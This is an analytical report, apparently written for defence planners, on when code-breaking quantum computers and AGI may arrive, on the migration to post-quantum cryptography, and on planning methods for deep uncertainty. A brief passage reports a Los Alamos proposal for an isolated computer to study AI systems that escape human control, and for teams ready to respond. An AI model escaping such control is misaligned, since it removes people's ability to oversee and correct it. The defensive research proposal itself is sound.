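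Better evidence should arrive by about the end of the decade. IonQ says that its Stage C work runs through 2029 and that DARPA will test several generations of its machines. Britain has a similar staged programme called ProQure. According to IonQ (2026), the British government has indicated a budget of up to £1 billion to buy large quantum computers after 2030.

Utility scale is also a different threshold from code-breaking. In July 2025 Stoutimore used Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 design, which needs 20 million qubits, as the benchmark for breaking RSA-2048. Estimates have fallen about twentyfold since that design, and breaking elliptic-curve keys takes even fewer qubits, so a machine large enough to be worth its cost in chemistry might well be large enough to break some keys. Planners should not assume that a useful machine will give them many years' warning of a code-breaking one.

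### What quantum experts say

The longest-running survey on code-breaking quantum computers comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. Since 2019, the institute has asked experts the same question: how likely is it that, within various periods, somebody will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours? Ivezic's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a review with the same title, gives the distribution of the answers.

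| Period | Average estimate | Experts who said about 50% or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years, to about 2035 | 28–49% | 13 of 26 |
| 15 years, to about 2040 | 51–70% | 18 of 26 |
| 20 years, to about 2045 | Roughly 60% or more (calculated below) | 24 of 26 |

Each average is a range because the experts chose bands instead of exact figures. The lower number is the average of the bottoms of the chosen bands, and the upper number is the average of the tops. The middle band runs from 30% to 70%, so the range is wide partly because of how the question was asked.

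The experts' twenty-year answers cover almost exactly the planning window. Of the 26 experts, 24 (92%) put the chance at about half or more, which does not mean that the chance is 92%. Nearly half of the 26 chose "extremely likely", which means above 99%. Even if the rest of the 24 meant only 30%, the bottom of the middle band, and the other two meant zero, the average would be close to 60%. The true average is probably well above that.

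The ten-year estimate rose sharply in a year, from the 19–34% reported in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024). Ivezic points out that the number of respondents fell from 37 in 2023 to 32 and then 26, so a few people joining or leaving could account for part of the rise. The surveys of 2019 to 2021 also gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than the latest one does, so opinion has not moved steadily towards earlier dates. Estimates fell in 2022 and 2023 and then rose again. Mosca and Piani attribute the fall to a change of mood after the pandemic.

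The survey question makes the threat look later than it is. Its 24-hour limit excludes slow machines, including one built to Gidney's 2025 design, which would take about five days per key. The question also leaves out elliptic-curve keys, which are easier to break. The survey closed before most of the large cuts in estimated machine size in early 2026, so the experts could not have taken them into account.

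The sample also includes no experts who work in China, while twelve work in Europe and nine in North America. Of the 22 who gave a view on secret research, a majority thought it could shift the date by two years or more. Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, a quantum-security company, and Ivezic runs a consultancy that helps clients defend against quantum attacks, so all three have a commercial interest in people taking the threat seriously. The answers came from experts such as Peter Shor and should not be dismissed, but this interest is a reason to compare them with other estimates. Ivezic cites one from Germany's information-security agency, the BSI, which expects a code-breaking quantum computer within 15 years and possibly within ten.

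DARPA's judgement and the survey are compatible. A slightly better than even chance of a useful machine by 2033 and a slightly worse than even chance of a fast code-breaking machine by 2035 are roughly what one would expect if the code-breaking machine were somewhat harder to build.

### Company roadmaps and how earlier ones turned out

Several companies aim to build fault-tolerant quantum computers by 2029. IBM expects to deliver its first that year, with 200 logical qubits, about a sixth of what an attack on elliptic-curve keys would need. Quantinuum plans a machine with 100 logical qubits in the second half of 2027 and a fully fault-tolerant one by 2029, according to Live Trading News' *Quantum Computing's Quarter* (2026). NATO's date for "reliable quantum computing capacity" is also 2029, which suggests that the alliance has in effect adopted the industry's timetable.

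Earlier roadmaps have a mixed record. In 2020 IBM promised chips with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and more than 1,000 in 2023, and it delivered all three on time. Quantinuum released Helios in 2025, as it had said in 2024 that it would. But Rigetti said in August 2018 that it would have a 128-qubit system within twelve months, and in late 2026 it was reporting results from a 108-qubit system.

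IBM met its qubit target without getting a proportionally better computer. As its chips grew, their components began to interfere with one another, a problem called crosstalk, and performance suffered. TechSpot's *IBM and Google say scalable quantum computers could arrive this decade* reports that IBM had to redesign the links between its qubits. The 2029 promises are more demanding because a fault-tolerant machine has to work as a whole, and no company has yet delivered one.

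Companies also publish roadmaps to attract investors. Quantinuum had revenue of $9.1 million and a net loss of $118 million in the third quarter of 2026. A company in that position depends on people believing in its later machines, and it has little reason to publish a cautious date. Planners could reasonably add a few years to roadmap dates, though the machines planned for 2029 would arrive well inside the planning window even if they were ten years late.

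### The 2028 target

On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14413, which starts a national effort to build a quantum computer for scientific discovery and deliver at least one to a Department of Energy facility. The order's text, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), gives no year for the computer. News reports usually link the order to 2028, but its deadline that year, 30 September, is for the Pentagon to field at least three kinds of quantum sensor.

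The 2028 date for the computer comes from officials. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, set it as a goal for private industry in November 2025, according to Semafor's *US Energy Department boosts quantum investments*. The department's *Energy Department Announces Initiative to Create and Deploy the World's First Scientifically Relevant ...* (2026) repeated the date the day after the signing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told reporters, "We believe this can happen by 2028." Energy Secretary Chris Wright went further at the ceremony, saying that the country "will have" error-corrected quantum computing during this administration, as Defense One's *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use* (2026) reports.

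A target is a goal that somebody wants and is prepared to push for, while a forecast is a judgement of what will happen and should come with a probability. Officials may sensibly choose a target they have only a one-in-three chance of meeting, because an ambitious date makes companies and agencies work faster. Missing it would not mean that anybody had been mistaken. Kratsios's word "can" is compatible with almost any probability. A planner who copied 2028 into a threat assessment would be treating a date meant to speed up work as evidence of what will happen.

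The target can also change. Washington Technology's *Energy unveils plan to create scientifically-relevant quantum computer* (2026) reports that the department first asked industry about machines with 150 to 250 logical qubits. The competition it opened in September offers awards starting at 100 logical qubits, with bonuses at 150 and 200. Only $2.5 million of the planned $215 million is for the 2026 financial year, and the rest depends on Congress, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE names 8 problems to judge fault-tolerant quantum systems*. Quantum companies told Semafor's *Quantum EOs leave much to be desired* that the executive order had not materially changed how they operate.

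### The sceptics' case

Some scientists doubt that large quantum computers will work at all. The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued for years that noise in such machines will affect many qubits at once. Error correction relies on errors being mostly scattered, so if Kalai is right, enlarging a code will eventually stop helping. The argument is serious because it concerns a possible law of nature, which would defeat every design at once and invalidate DARPA's reasoning about separate obstacles.

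Test results so far favour the builders. On Google's and Quantinuum's machines, larger codes have made fewer errors, about as theory predicts, but those codes are still small. When Google ran a simpler code for much longer in 2024, it found bursts of correlated errors about once an hour. If every burst ruined a calculation, a twelve-hour run of the kind in Gidney's RSA design would succeed about once in 160,000 attempts. A twenty-minute attack on an elliptic-curve key would still succeed about seven times in ten, although a machine thousands of times larger would probably suffer bursts more often. Engineers had already made bursts a few hundred times rarer than on an earlier Google chip, where cosmic rays caused them about every ten seconds. Correlated noise currently seems to be a fault that engineers can reduce, but nobody has shown how far.

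Other sceptics accept the physics but doubt the engineering. Subodh Kulkarni, Rigetti's chief executive, told TechSpot that stacking larger numbers of qubits together "creates a bizarre effect we can't control anymore". The remark is more telling because Kulkarni has a commercial interest in optimism. Builders reply that they have solved such problems before, as IBM did when a redesign fixed its crosstalk. Bill Coish, a physicist at McGill University who answered the Global Risk Institute's survey, reviewed the bottlenecks of each type of machine and concluded that they were "primarily at the level of engineering". Coish expects somebody to break RSA within 15 to 20 years. That forecast is reasonable, but each redesign takes time, and a few slow ones could use up much of the window.

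The strongest objection for companies is that quantum computers may have few profitable uses. The NSA (2026), America's signals-intelligence agency, started a programme with the Army in June that is still looking for new algorithms with a quantum advantage, more than thirty years after Shor found his. Ordinary computers also keep improving, and AI now predicts the properties of many materials that people once thought would require a quantum computer. A company could therefore build a large, working quantum computer and never recover its cost.

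This objection matters much less to a defence ministry. An intelligence service would pay for a quantum computer that could only break codes, so a lack of commercial uses would slow development by reducing private investment but would not remove the reason to build the machines. UA.News' *Pentagon announces $350 million initiative for quantum computing*, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, cites an official Chinese newspaper's report that the People's Liberation Army is developing more than ten experimental tools for quantum cyberwarfare. The report does not indicate how well any of them work, but it suggests that a state might keep funding the work if private investors stopped.

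### Which military uses have numbers behind them

The Pentagon hopes that quantum computers will help it design better weapons and vehicles, and some of these hopes rest on detailed calculations. Stoutimore's presentation plots optimistic and pessimistic estimates, taken from published research, of the qubits and operations needed for about a dozen uses, including new rocket propellants, corrosion-resistant materials, magnetic materials and fluid dynamics. The Department of Energy's list of eight test problems, published in October, includes some similar topics, such as chemical reactions, materials under the extreme conditions inside a fusion reactor, and the structure of atomic nuclei.

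The case for quantum computers is strongest for molecules and materials, because how fast a propellant burns or a hull corrodes depends on the behaviour of electrons, which is the kind of problem quantum computers suit best. The estimates show how large a machine these calculations need, but not that the results would be much better than those a navy can already get from supercomputers and saltwater corrosion tests.

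A quantum advantage in fluid dynamics, which matters for aircraft, submarines and missiles, is less certain, even though estimates exist. Each run yields only one reading, so a designer could get a single figure such as total drag, but recovering the whole pattern of flow would take so many runs that the advantage could disappear.

The case for using quantum computers in logistics is mostly speculative. UA.News lists logistics among their uses, and briefings often promise better routes and schedules. These claims usually rest on Grover's method, which cuts the number of steps in a search to roughly its square root. If checking one supply plan takes 10,000 Toffoli gates, Google's half-million-qubit design, at about 65,000 gates a second, would check six or seven plans a second, while an ordinary computer might check a billion. The quantum computer would catch up only on a search so large that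 both machines needed about nine months. Against a hundred ordinary computers, it would catch up after about 75 years. Planners also rarely search every possibility, because good shortcuts exist. A better quantum algorithm may turn up, and University of Maryland's *UMD ARLIS Researchers Awarded $34.8M Research Contract to Advance DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative* (2026) describes a four-and-a-half-year contract that includes looking for uses in optimisation. Until somebody finds one, defence planners should not count on quantum computers for logistics. The same goes for battlefield image recognition and faster training of AI, for which the evidence is weaker still.

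Even the well-supported uses would reach armed forces late in the planning window. If a utility-scale machine existed in 2033 and soon suggested a better propellant, chemists would have to make it, engineers would have to test it for safety and ageing, and factories would have to produce it in quantity. If that took about a decade, as a modest warhead change does, new materials from quantum computers would enter service in the mid-2040s. A code-breaking machine, by contrast, could do damage within a week of being switched on.

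## Which decisions cannot wait until the dates are known?

A ministry can decide when to replace its encryption without knowing when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist, because for long-lived secrets the best time to replace it is the same for almost any plausible date. There is no comparable fix for AGI, though some preparations make sense whenever it arrives.

### Mosca's inequality

Because an adversary can harvest messages now and decrypt them later, systems that have to keep secrets for a long time need new encryption well before a code-breaking machine exists, as Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, points out. Mosca, who also co-wrote the Global Risk Institute's survey, reduced the problem to three quantities. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must last, *y* the number of years needed to change the encryption, and *z* the number of years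 until an adversary has a code-breaking machine. Some secrets will become readable while they still matter if:

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose that in 2026 a ministry holds secrets that must last 25 years (*x*), such as the names of its agents. It needs five years to change its encryption (*y*), and an adversary's machine first runs in 2036, ten years away (*z*). Then *x* + *y* is 30 and *z* is 10. Messages sent in 2031, just before the change is complete, stay sensitive until 2056, so the adversary can read them for 20 years while they still matter. Anything the adversary has already recorded since 2011 will also still be sensitive in 2036, and no change made now can protect it.

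| Adversary's machine first runs in | Years for which messages sent in 2031 are readable while still sensitive | Year by which the ministry should have started the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 25 | 2001 |
| 2036 | 20 | 2006 |
| 2041 | 15 | 2011 |
| 2046 | 10 | 2016 |
| 2051 | 5 | 2021 |
| 2056 | 0 | 2026 |

If a quantum computer arrives in 2046 rather than 2036, the period of exposure halves, but the ministry should still start now. Waiting is safe only if planners are confident that no such machine will run before 2056. If one runs earlier, each year of delay exposes another year's worth of messages.

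The date matters more for secrets that expire quickly. A patrol plan that is worthless after a month has an *x* close to zero, so a ministry that needs five years to change its encryption could start five years before the machine arrives. But five years is optimistic. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that sets encryption standards, found that past changes took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use. A ministry that needs 15 years and expects a machine in 2041 has to start in 2026, even if none of its messages needs to stay secret for more than a day.

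The inequality describes what an adversary could read, which may be far more than it will read. To decrypt a conversation, the adversary must have recorded the opening exchange in which the two sides agreed on a key. It also needs time on a quantum computer, and Gidney's 2025 design would break only about 70 RSA keys a year. If an older system uses the same RSA key for every connection, breaking that key could expose years of traffic. Where each connection has its own key, the adversary would have to choose a few targets.

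ExecutiveGov's *GAO*, an article on federal preparations, reports that the NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. A ministry usually cannot tell whether anyone has recorded its traffic, so it has to assume that someone has.

Most digital signatures can change slightly later than the encryption that protects secrets, because forged orders and software updates become a danger only once a machine can forge them. The exceptions are signatures checked by a device whose method of checking cannot be changed after it leaves the factory. For such a device, *x* is the number of years it will stay in service.

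### Deadlines without a date

On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). The order gives no year for the arrival of a code-breaking machine, but it requires civilian agencies' most important systems to use post-quantum cryptography for key establishment by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. Key establishment is the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. It should come first because "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks exploit it.

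The order also gives officials until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule requiring certain federal contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030.

Two days later the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies' spending, issued instructions in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Agencies are to spend 2026 and 2027 finding out where they use vulnerable encryption, then run trials, and switch their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2030. Digital signatures follow in 2031 and everything else by 2035. OMB gives priority to any system whose data will still be sensitive in 2030, which will include a great deal of government data. Agencies must also identify systems that cannot use the new methods and prioritise them for replacement or closure.

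In October, NIST set a timetable for retiring cryptographic methods that are vulnerable to quantum computers. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lists these methods and what should replace them. NIST will "deprecate" the vulnerable methods after 2030 and "disallow" them after 2035. Owners may keep using a deprecated method if they assess the risk and accept it, but NIST's rules prohibit using a disallowed one (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*).

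Britain and the European Union had set similar dates in 2025. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to find their vulnerable encryption and plan its replacement by 2028, replace it in their highest-priority systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. EU member states agreed a joint roadmap under which each should begin by the end of 2026, protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and protect as many of the remaining systems as feasible by the end of 2035. Both documents are guidance, whereas the American order binds federal agencies.

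| Who | Most important systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | End of 2030 for key establishment, end of 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| US Department of War | Able to use the new methods by the end of 2030 | In use by the end of 2031, with exceptions |
| Britain | 2031 | 2035 |
| European Union | End of 2030 for high-risk uses | End of 2035, where feasible |

*PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) covers 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep setting earlier deadlines. Officials set these deadlines largely according to how fast organisations can move, so the similarity of the dates is not evidence that a quantum computer able to break current encryption will arrive in the 2030s. The American 2035 target dates from a memorandum of May 2022. The estimated size of the machine needed to break RSA-2048 has since shrunk about twentyfold,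 but the deadline for ordinary systems has not moved. Based on the estimates in the Global Risk Institute's survey, systems that wait for the final deadline have a substantial chance of changing too late.

### Will agencies meet the deadlines?

The early deadlines require a much faster change than any NIST has seen. NIST published the first post-quantum standards in August 2024, which gave agencies a little over six years to protect their most important systems. Earlier changes took 10 to 20 years. NIST says the deadlines "leave little margin", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026).

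Auditors found that US federal agencies had made a poor start on replacing vulnerable encryption. *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, checked whether 24 large agencies had listed their vulnerable systems, worked out the cost of replacing them and tested the new methods. None had fully done all three. MeriTalk's article on the audit, *GAO*, adds that only one agency had a complete list of its priority systems, that 18 said they lacked expertise and that none had tested post-quantum cryptography on its own systems. The findings date from September 2025, before the executive order, so agencies may have improved since. But an agency that did not know where it used RSA in 2025 will struggle to remove it by 2030.

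Moving early to quantum-resistant encryption costs money that would look wasted if a code-breaking quantum computer never arrived. The US government estimates that the move will cost about $7.1 billion for priority civilian systems, but much of that would go to replacing old systems that agencies would eventually have to replace anyway.

A more serious worry is that the new methods are young, and a hasty ministry might adopt one with a hidden flaw. In 2022 two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The usual precaution is a hybrid, in which the two sides agree on one secret by an old method and another by a new one, then combine them to make the working key. An attacker then has to break both methods. NIST regards hybrids as a temporary measure because they add cost and complexity.

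A ministry should also make its encryption easy to change again, which engineers call cryptographic agility. OMB recommends, for example, that software read its encryption method from a settings file, so that administrators can change the method without issuing a new program. This is useful whatever happens to quantum computers, because a mathematician or an AI system might find a flaw in a post-quantum method at any time.

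### Weapons, satellites and radios

Executive Order 14412 excludes national security systems, the computers and networks that governments use for intelligence, military command and weapons. A separate policy requires new commercial products for these systems to support quantum-resistant methods from 2027, according to ExecutiveGov.

The *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, requires every system in the department to be able to use post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 or leave service. Every remaining system must be using it by the end of 2031. National security systems must use methods from the NSA's stricter approved list. According to the foreword, the change will affect "nearly every deployed military asset" in some way.

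Replacing today's signatures is difficult partly because the new ones are larger. An elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes. Regenscheid (2026), a NIST specialist, lists 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA, the main replacement, and warns of trouble where bandwidth is scarce, as with GPS. The oldest civilian GPS signal carries 50 bits of data a second. Even if it carried nothing else, it would take about ten seconds to send an elliptic-curve signature and about six and a half minutes to send the smallest ML-DSA one.

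Radios have a milder form of the same problem. Encrypted voice on a narrow radio channel often runs at 2,400 bits a second. At that speed, two radios would need about ten seconds to agree on a key with the strongest version of the new method, and less than one second with elliptic curves. Many military radios avoid this delay for now because users load shared secret keys in advance, which Shor's algorithm does not threaten. The Department of War still accepts such keys from the NSA in its most secure devices, but intends to move tactical radios to post-quantum cryptography as well.

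Testing takes longer than writing the new software. A ministry can update a web browser overnight, but a change to a missile's software means testing the missile again, and the NSA has to certify every high-assurance encryption device. The department expects users of commercial cloud services to notice little, while complicated weapons will probably need a lot of time and money. It lets the owners of old systems replace the encryption, move to new hardware or retire the system.

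Satellites are the hardest case because most of them cannot receive new hardware after launch. The strategy tells operators to upgrade those that can run the new methods, and either deal with the weaknesses of the rest or retire them before the deadline. It also says commanders should not sacrifice fighting ability during the change. A commander with a working satellite and no replacement cannot obey both instructions. The deadlines apply "unless otherwise noted", so the strategy's effect will depend on how many exceptions the department grants.

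Allies complicate the timetable further because a data link works only if both ends use the same encryption method. The department counts a link as protected only when nothing on it still relies on the old encryption. If American forces finish switching in 2031 and a British system on the same link switches in 2035, the Americans must either keep the old method running for four years or stop communicating with that system.

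The department does not count longer RSA keys as protection against quantum computers. Doubling a key's length makes it vastly harder for an ordinary computer to break, but it multiplies the arithmetic in Shor's method, which a quantum computer would use, only about eightfold.

The other is quantum key distribution, which sends keys as quantum particles. The department forbids its use for security and says that it introduces new technical risks, even though NATO expects it to provide fully secure lines of communication. Ferrazzini (2025), who runs a quantum policy consultancy, recommends in *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* that Europe balance it with post-quantum cryptography, including on satellites. For most military traffic the American position is safer, because post-quantum cryptography works over existing radios and cables, while quantum key distribution needs special equipment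 at both ends.

These problems are much easier to solve in equipment that does not exist yet. NIST says that makers of long-lived devices whose signature-checking code can't be updated must build in quantum-resistant signatures from the start. A vulnerable signature check built into the first Columbia-class submarine today could outlast every deadline above by decades.

### Is there a comparable remedy for AGI?

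A planner can list the encryption to replace before quantum computers arrive, but cannot make a similar list for AGI, because AGI could find weaknesses that nobody has yet thought to look for.

Generous and colleagues nevertheless argue that ministries must act before they know the date, because they expect AI to make a country's weapons programmes and the science available to its adversaries advance at increasingly different speeds.

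Their case depends largely on the cost of research. They imagine six experts, each paid $20,000 a month, looking for a new way to factor large numbers. The team costs about $1.4 million a year and, if very efficient, might have one promising idea in that time. By their estimate, AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At about 30 cents a try, the agents would be better value even if each attempt had only one five-millionth of the team's chance of success. They also cite research finding that important discoveries in materials come more than 50% more slowly on average when the people who hold the necessary ideas are several acquaintances apart, a delay that an AI system trained on all their fields would avoid.

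The cost argument applies only where a computer can check an answer with little computation. Factoring meets this condition, and in a public contest amateurs with AI agents improved on Google's code-breaking circuit within months, as we would expect from the argument. Generous and colleagues also mention new ways of detecting undersea vehicles, but the argument applies less well there because a promising detection method has to work in a noisy ocean, and a navy can run only a limited number of sea trials.

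They propose that the American nuclear weapons laboratories build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing centre whose AI agents would search for new defence technologies and anticipate what rivals could discover. A new organisation inside the laboratories, protected from their usual routines, would test ways of working with AI. They also want closer ties with AI companies, an isolated computer for studying AI systems that escape human control, and teams ready to respond if one does.

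One proposal is for the United States to prepare many different means of striking back, including some it has developed but never deployed, in case a breakthrough stopped it from retaliating after an attack. A single discovery is unlikely to defeat them all. The proposal's supporters accept that this could start a dangerous arms race, and they admit that they have found no satisfactory answer to AI that gives small groups the power to do great harm.

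All three wrote for Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that would receive the new computing centre, so they have an interest in the proposal. They call it a "reasonable guess" that rivals are or soon will be producing tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week, but give no evidence for it. They also wrote in November 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

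### From capability to fielding

The two-clock argument compares how fast an adversary can discover something with how slowly the United States can change its equipment. But an adversary usually has to build something too. If an AI system designs a better torpedo, the adversary still has to manufacture it, test it and train crews to use it, and its procurement may be as slow as any other country's.

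The argument is stronger for discoveries that need no new hardware. A better way of analysing recordings from sonar sensors already on the seabed could be in use within months, as could a new attack on a computer network. A sudden improvement in software is therefore a bigger risk for a submarine designer than a new type of enemy submarine.

The change to quantum-resistant encryption is a useful measure of how long a country's own forces take to field new technology. The case is unusually favourable because the replacement already exists, and there is a public standard, a presidential order and a deadline. Even so, the Pentagon gives itself until the end of 2031 to use standards that NIST published in August 2024, and it expects exceptions. Putting AGI to work across an armed force would mean changing jobs, training and the chain of responsibility as well as software. If AGI arrived in 2036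 and took as long to field as earlier changes of encryption, 10 to 20 years, it would reach the whole force between 2046 and 2056.

Some changes would arrive much sooner. Office work that already runs on commercial cloud services could change within a year or two, and the rapid growth of the Pentagon's AI platform suggests that staff will adopt a chatbot quickly if given one. War can also shorten adoption, because forces under fire accept risks that peacetime officials would not. AGI might speed up its own adoption by writing and testing the software that connects it to old equipment, although a nuclear safety board would probably still want people to check the results.

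Slow fielding is a reason to expect little benefit from AGI soon after it arrives, but it doesn't justify delaying preparation, because Mosca's reasoning still applies. A force that needs ten years to put AI to good use would have to start in 2026 to be ready if AGI comes in 2036. The slow parts are secure computers, contracts, trained testers and rules about who answers for a machine's mistakes, and a ministry can begin on all of them before it knows which model it will use. Rivals may also be quicker, since Generous and colleagues say that Chinese AI companies already work closely with the People's Liberation Army.

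### Sorting the decisions

A planner can sort current decisions by asking whether the choice would change if the technology arrived in 2032 or after 2046.

| Decision | Does it depend on the date? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replace key establishment for secrets that must last decades | No | Stored messages are at risk from any machine before the mid-2050s |
| List every use of vulnerable encryption | No | Every later step needs the list |
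| Require replaceable encryption and signature checks in new equipment | No | The change is cheap in a design and may be impossible after launch |
| Prepare secure computing, contracts and testers for AI | Very little | Existing models are already useful enough to justify it |
| Replace encryption on messages that lose their value within days | Partly | The machine's date matters, but the change may take 10 to 20 years |
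| Retire a working satellite early | Yes | The gain depends on a machine appearing before the satellite would have retired |
| Build a very large military AI computing centre | Mostly | Chips bought years too early will be out of date |
| Stop recruiting analysts or cancel a crewed ship | Yes | Neither is easy to reverse if AGI comes late |

Whether to replace a satellite early can depend on when quantum computers arrive. Suppose a satellite with old encryption would normally retire in 2034, and the ministry could replace it in 2031 at great expense. Early replacement protects the satellite's control signals only if an adversary has a quantum computer that can break the encryption between 2031 and 2034. If the satellite also carries long-lived secrets, the case for early replacement is much stronger, because an adversary can record them now and decrypt them whenever such a computer arrives.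 The ministry may therefore need to decide separately for each kind of signal the satellite carries.

Recruitment depends on the date of AGI in a similar way, and mistakes take longer to correct. If a ministry stopped hiring intelligence analysts in 2027 because it expected AGI in 2032, and AGI came in 2045, by the early 2040s its newest analysts would have served for about 15 years. It would have no juniors to replace those who retired, and it could not hire analysts elsewhere in large numbers. If it kept hiring and AGI came in 2032, it would have some analysts it no longer needed, but it could retrain them or let them leave.

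Only some decisions about new ships and aircraft depend on when the technologies arrive. Whether to build a crewed ship at all depends on how soon machines could replace the crew. Once a ministry has decided to build one, it makes sense, whatever the dates, to leave spare space, electrical power and cooling for future computers, and to buy the right to change the ship's software without going back to the original manufacturer.

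## How should planners choose assumptions without knowing the dates?

Some decisions, such as whether to keep recruiting intelligence analysts, depend on when AGI arrives, and a ministry has to make them without knowing the date. Defence researchers have developed several methods for this, which differ mainly in how many futures a planner considers and what the planner does about those the plan could not handle.

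Researchers call this problem deep uncertainty. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines it as a situation in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely future events are or which model best links actions to consequences. Davis (2012), who reviewed two decades of RAND's work on the subject, adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Engineers broadly agree on what a code-breaking quantum computer needs and what it would do, so the uncertainty is mainly about the odds of building a large machine by a given year. With AGI, experts disagree about the odds, about whether bigger versions of today's models will get there, and about whether the result would make its owner safer. A planning method that suits one technology may therefore suit the other badly.

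### Planning for the most likely future

The traditional method is to work out the most likely future and plan for it. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a RAND study for the US Army, consider this reasonable in a stable period such as the Cold War. In uncertain times, they argue, no single future is very likely, so a plan built on one can be seriously wrong. The method survives because officials need it. Cancian (2022), in *Forecasting the World of 2030-2040*, says planners yearn for single forecasts to help them plan budgets and long-term purchases and justify them to Congress.

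A ministry might assume that AGI will arrive in 2042 and a code-breaking quantum computer in 2038. In the past, one in seven long-range technology forecasts has been roughly right. If each date has the same chance and the errors are unrelated, the chance that both are roughly right is about one in fifty.

Political forecasts are no more reliable. In *Driving in the Dark*, Danzig (2011), a former US Secretary of the Navy, repeats an American military document's account of Britain's changing strategic concerns. In 1900 a British strategist worried about France. By 1910 France was an ally and Germany the enemy, and by 1920 Britain was in a naval race with the United States and Japan, its allies in the war it had just won. Danzig also argues that timing is harder to predict than substance. Europeans had discussed a great war for decades before 1914, yet bond prices did not fall significantly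 in the weeks after the assassination that set it off.

### Several futures, or a list of abilities

In scenario planning, staff write several contrasting futures and ask how a plan would fare in each. The most famous success comes from the oil company Shell. Dewar and colleagues describe how Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field while western Europe informally limited Soviet gas and oil to 35% of its market. Shell's planners imagined a Soviet Union that reformed and opened up, which could end the limit and lower the price. They identified Mikhail Gorbachev as a possible leader of such a change. Because that future was plausible, Shell cut the platform's costs and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves for half their price six months earlier. The story comes from Peter Schwartz, who helped run Shell's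 scenario work, and people rarely tell such stories about scenarios that came to nothing.

For AGI and quantum computing, the obvious set is four futures: both arrive by 2046, only AGI does, only a code-breaking quantum computer does, or neither does. Four futures are easy to discuss, but they group together very different outcomes, such as an ally building AGI in 2030 and a rival building it in 2045. Danzig quotes RAND analysts who call any small set of scenarios for a complex future "ultimately arbitrary".

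Staff must then decide what to buy when different futures require different resources. Suppose a force needs 1,000 analysts without AGI and 100 with it. Planning for the average, 550, would suit neither. Abbass and colleagues warn against averaging because each result describes a plausible future and is not a measurement error. They also warn that planning for the worst case overstates the resources a force needs.

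Capabilities-based planning starts from what a force must be able to do, whoever the enemy turns out to be. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) defines it as planning under uncertainty for capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces planners to choose. In one study that Davis describes, analysts explored many possible uses of a fast, non-nuclear long-range strike and reduced them to three tests of whether a weapon could respond quickly, find moving targets and destroy deeply buried ones. A weapon that passed all three would probably work in most situations that might arise.

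To prepare for these technologies, a ministry might want to be able to prove that an order is genuine after someone has broken its digital signatures, run a headquarters for a month after losing its AI supplier, and repair software flaws faster than a rival's AI can exploit them. Planners can set these goals without knowing when either technology will arrive. But the last goal needs a specific repair time before a ministry can buy the means to meet it, and that time depends on how good the rival's AI is. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* concludes that planners need to combine planning around threats with planning around capabilities. This seems right for quantum code-breaking, where the threat is specific enough to set the requirement. It helps less with AGI, because a list of capabilities can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of.

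### Finding the assumptions that hold up a plan

Assumption-based planning starts from the plan a ministry already has. James Dewar and other RAND researchers developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, and it has five steps:

1. List the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would significantly change the plan.
2. Work out which of them could plausibly fail within the planning period.
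3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming weaker or stronger.
4. Take shaping actions, which make a failure less likely (or more likely, if the planners would welcome it).
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

To help the Army with the second step, the researchers asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. The experts saw one another's questions, revised their own and ranked them. One asked whether the United States was still the world's policeman, another whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons and transport. Because the experts had no news of the intervening years, they couldn't just extend current trends. The sample was small and everyone worked at RAND,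 though nearly half were serving officers. A ministry could repeat the exercise in an afternoon. Someone would probably ask whether headquarters still employ analysts. That question would expose the assumption that skilled people will stay scarce, which NATO, Britain and New Zealand have all made without arguing for it.

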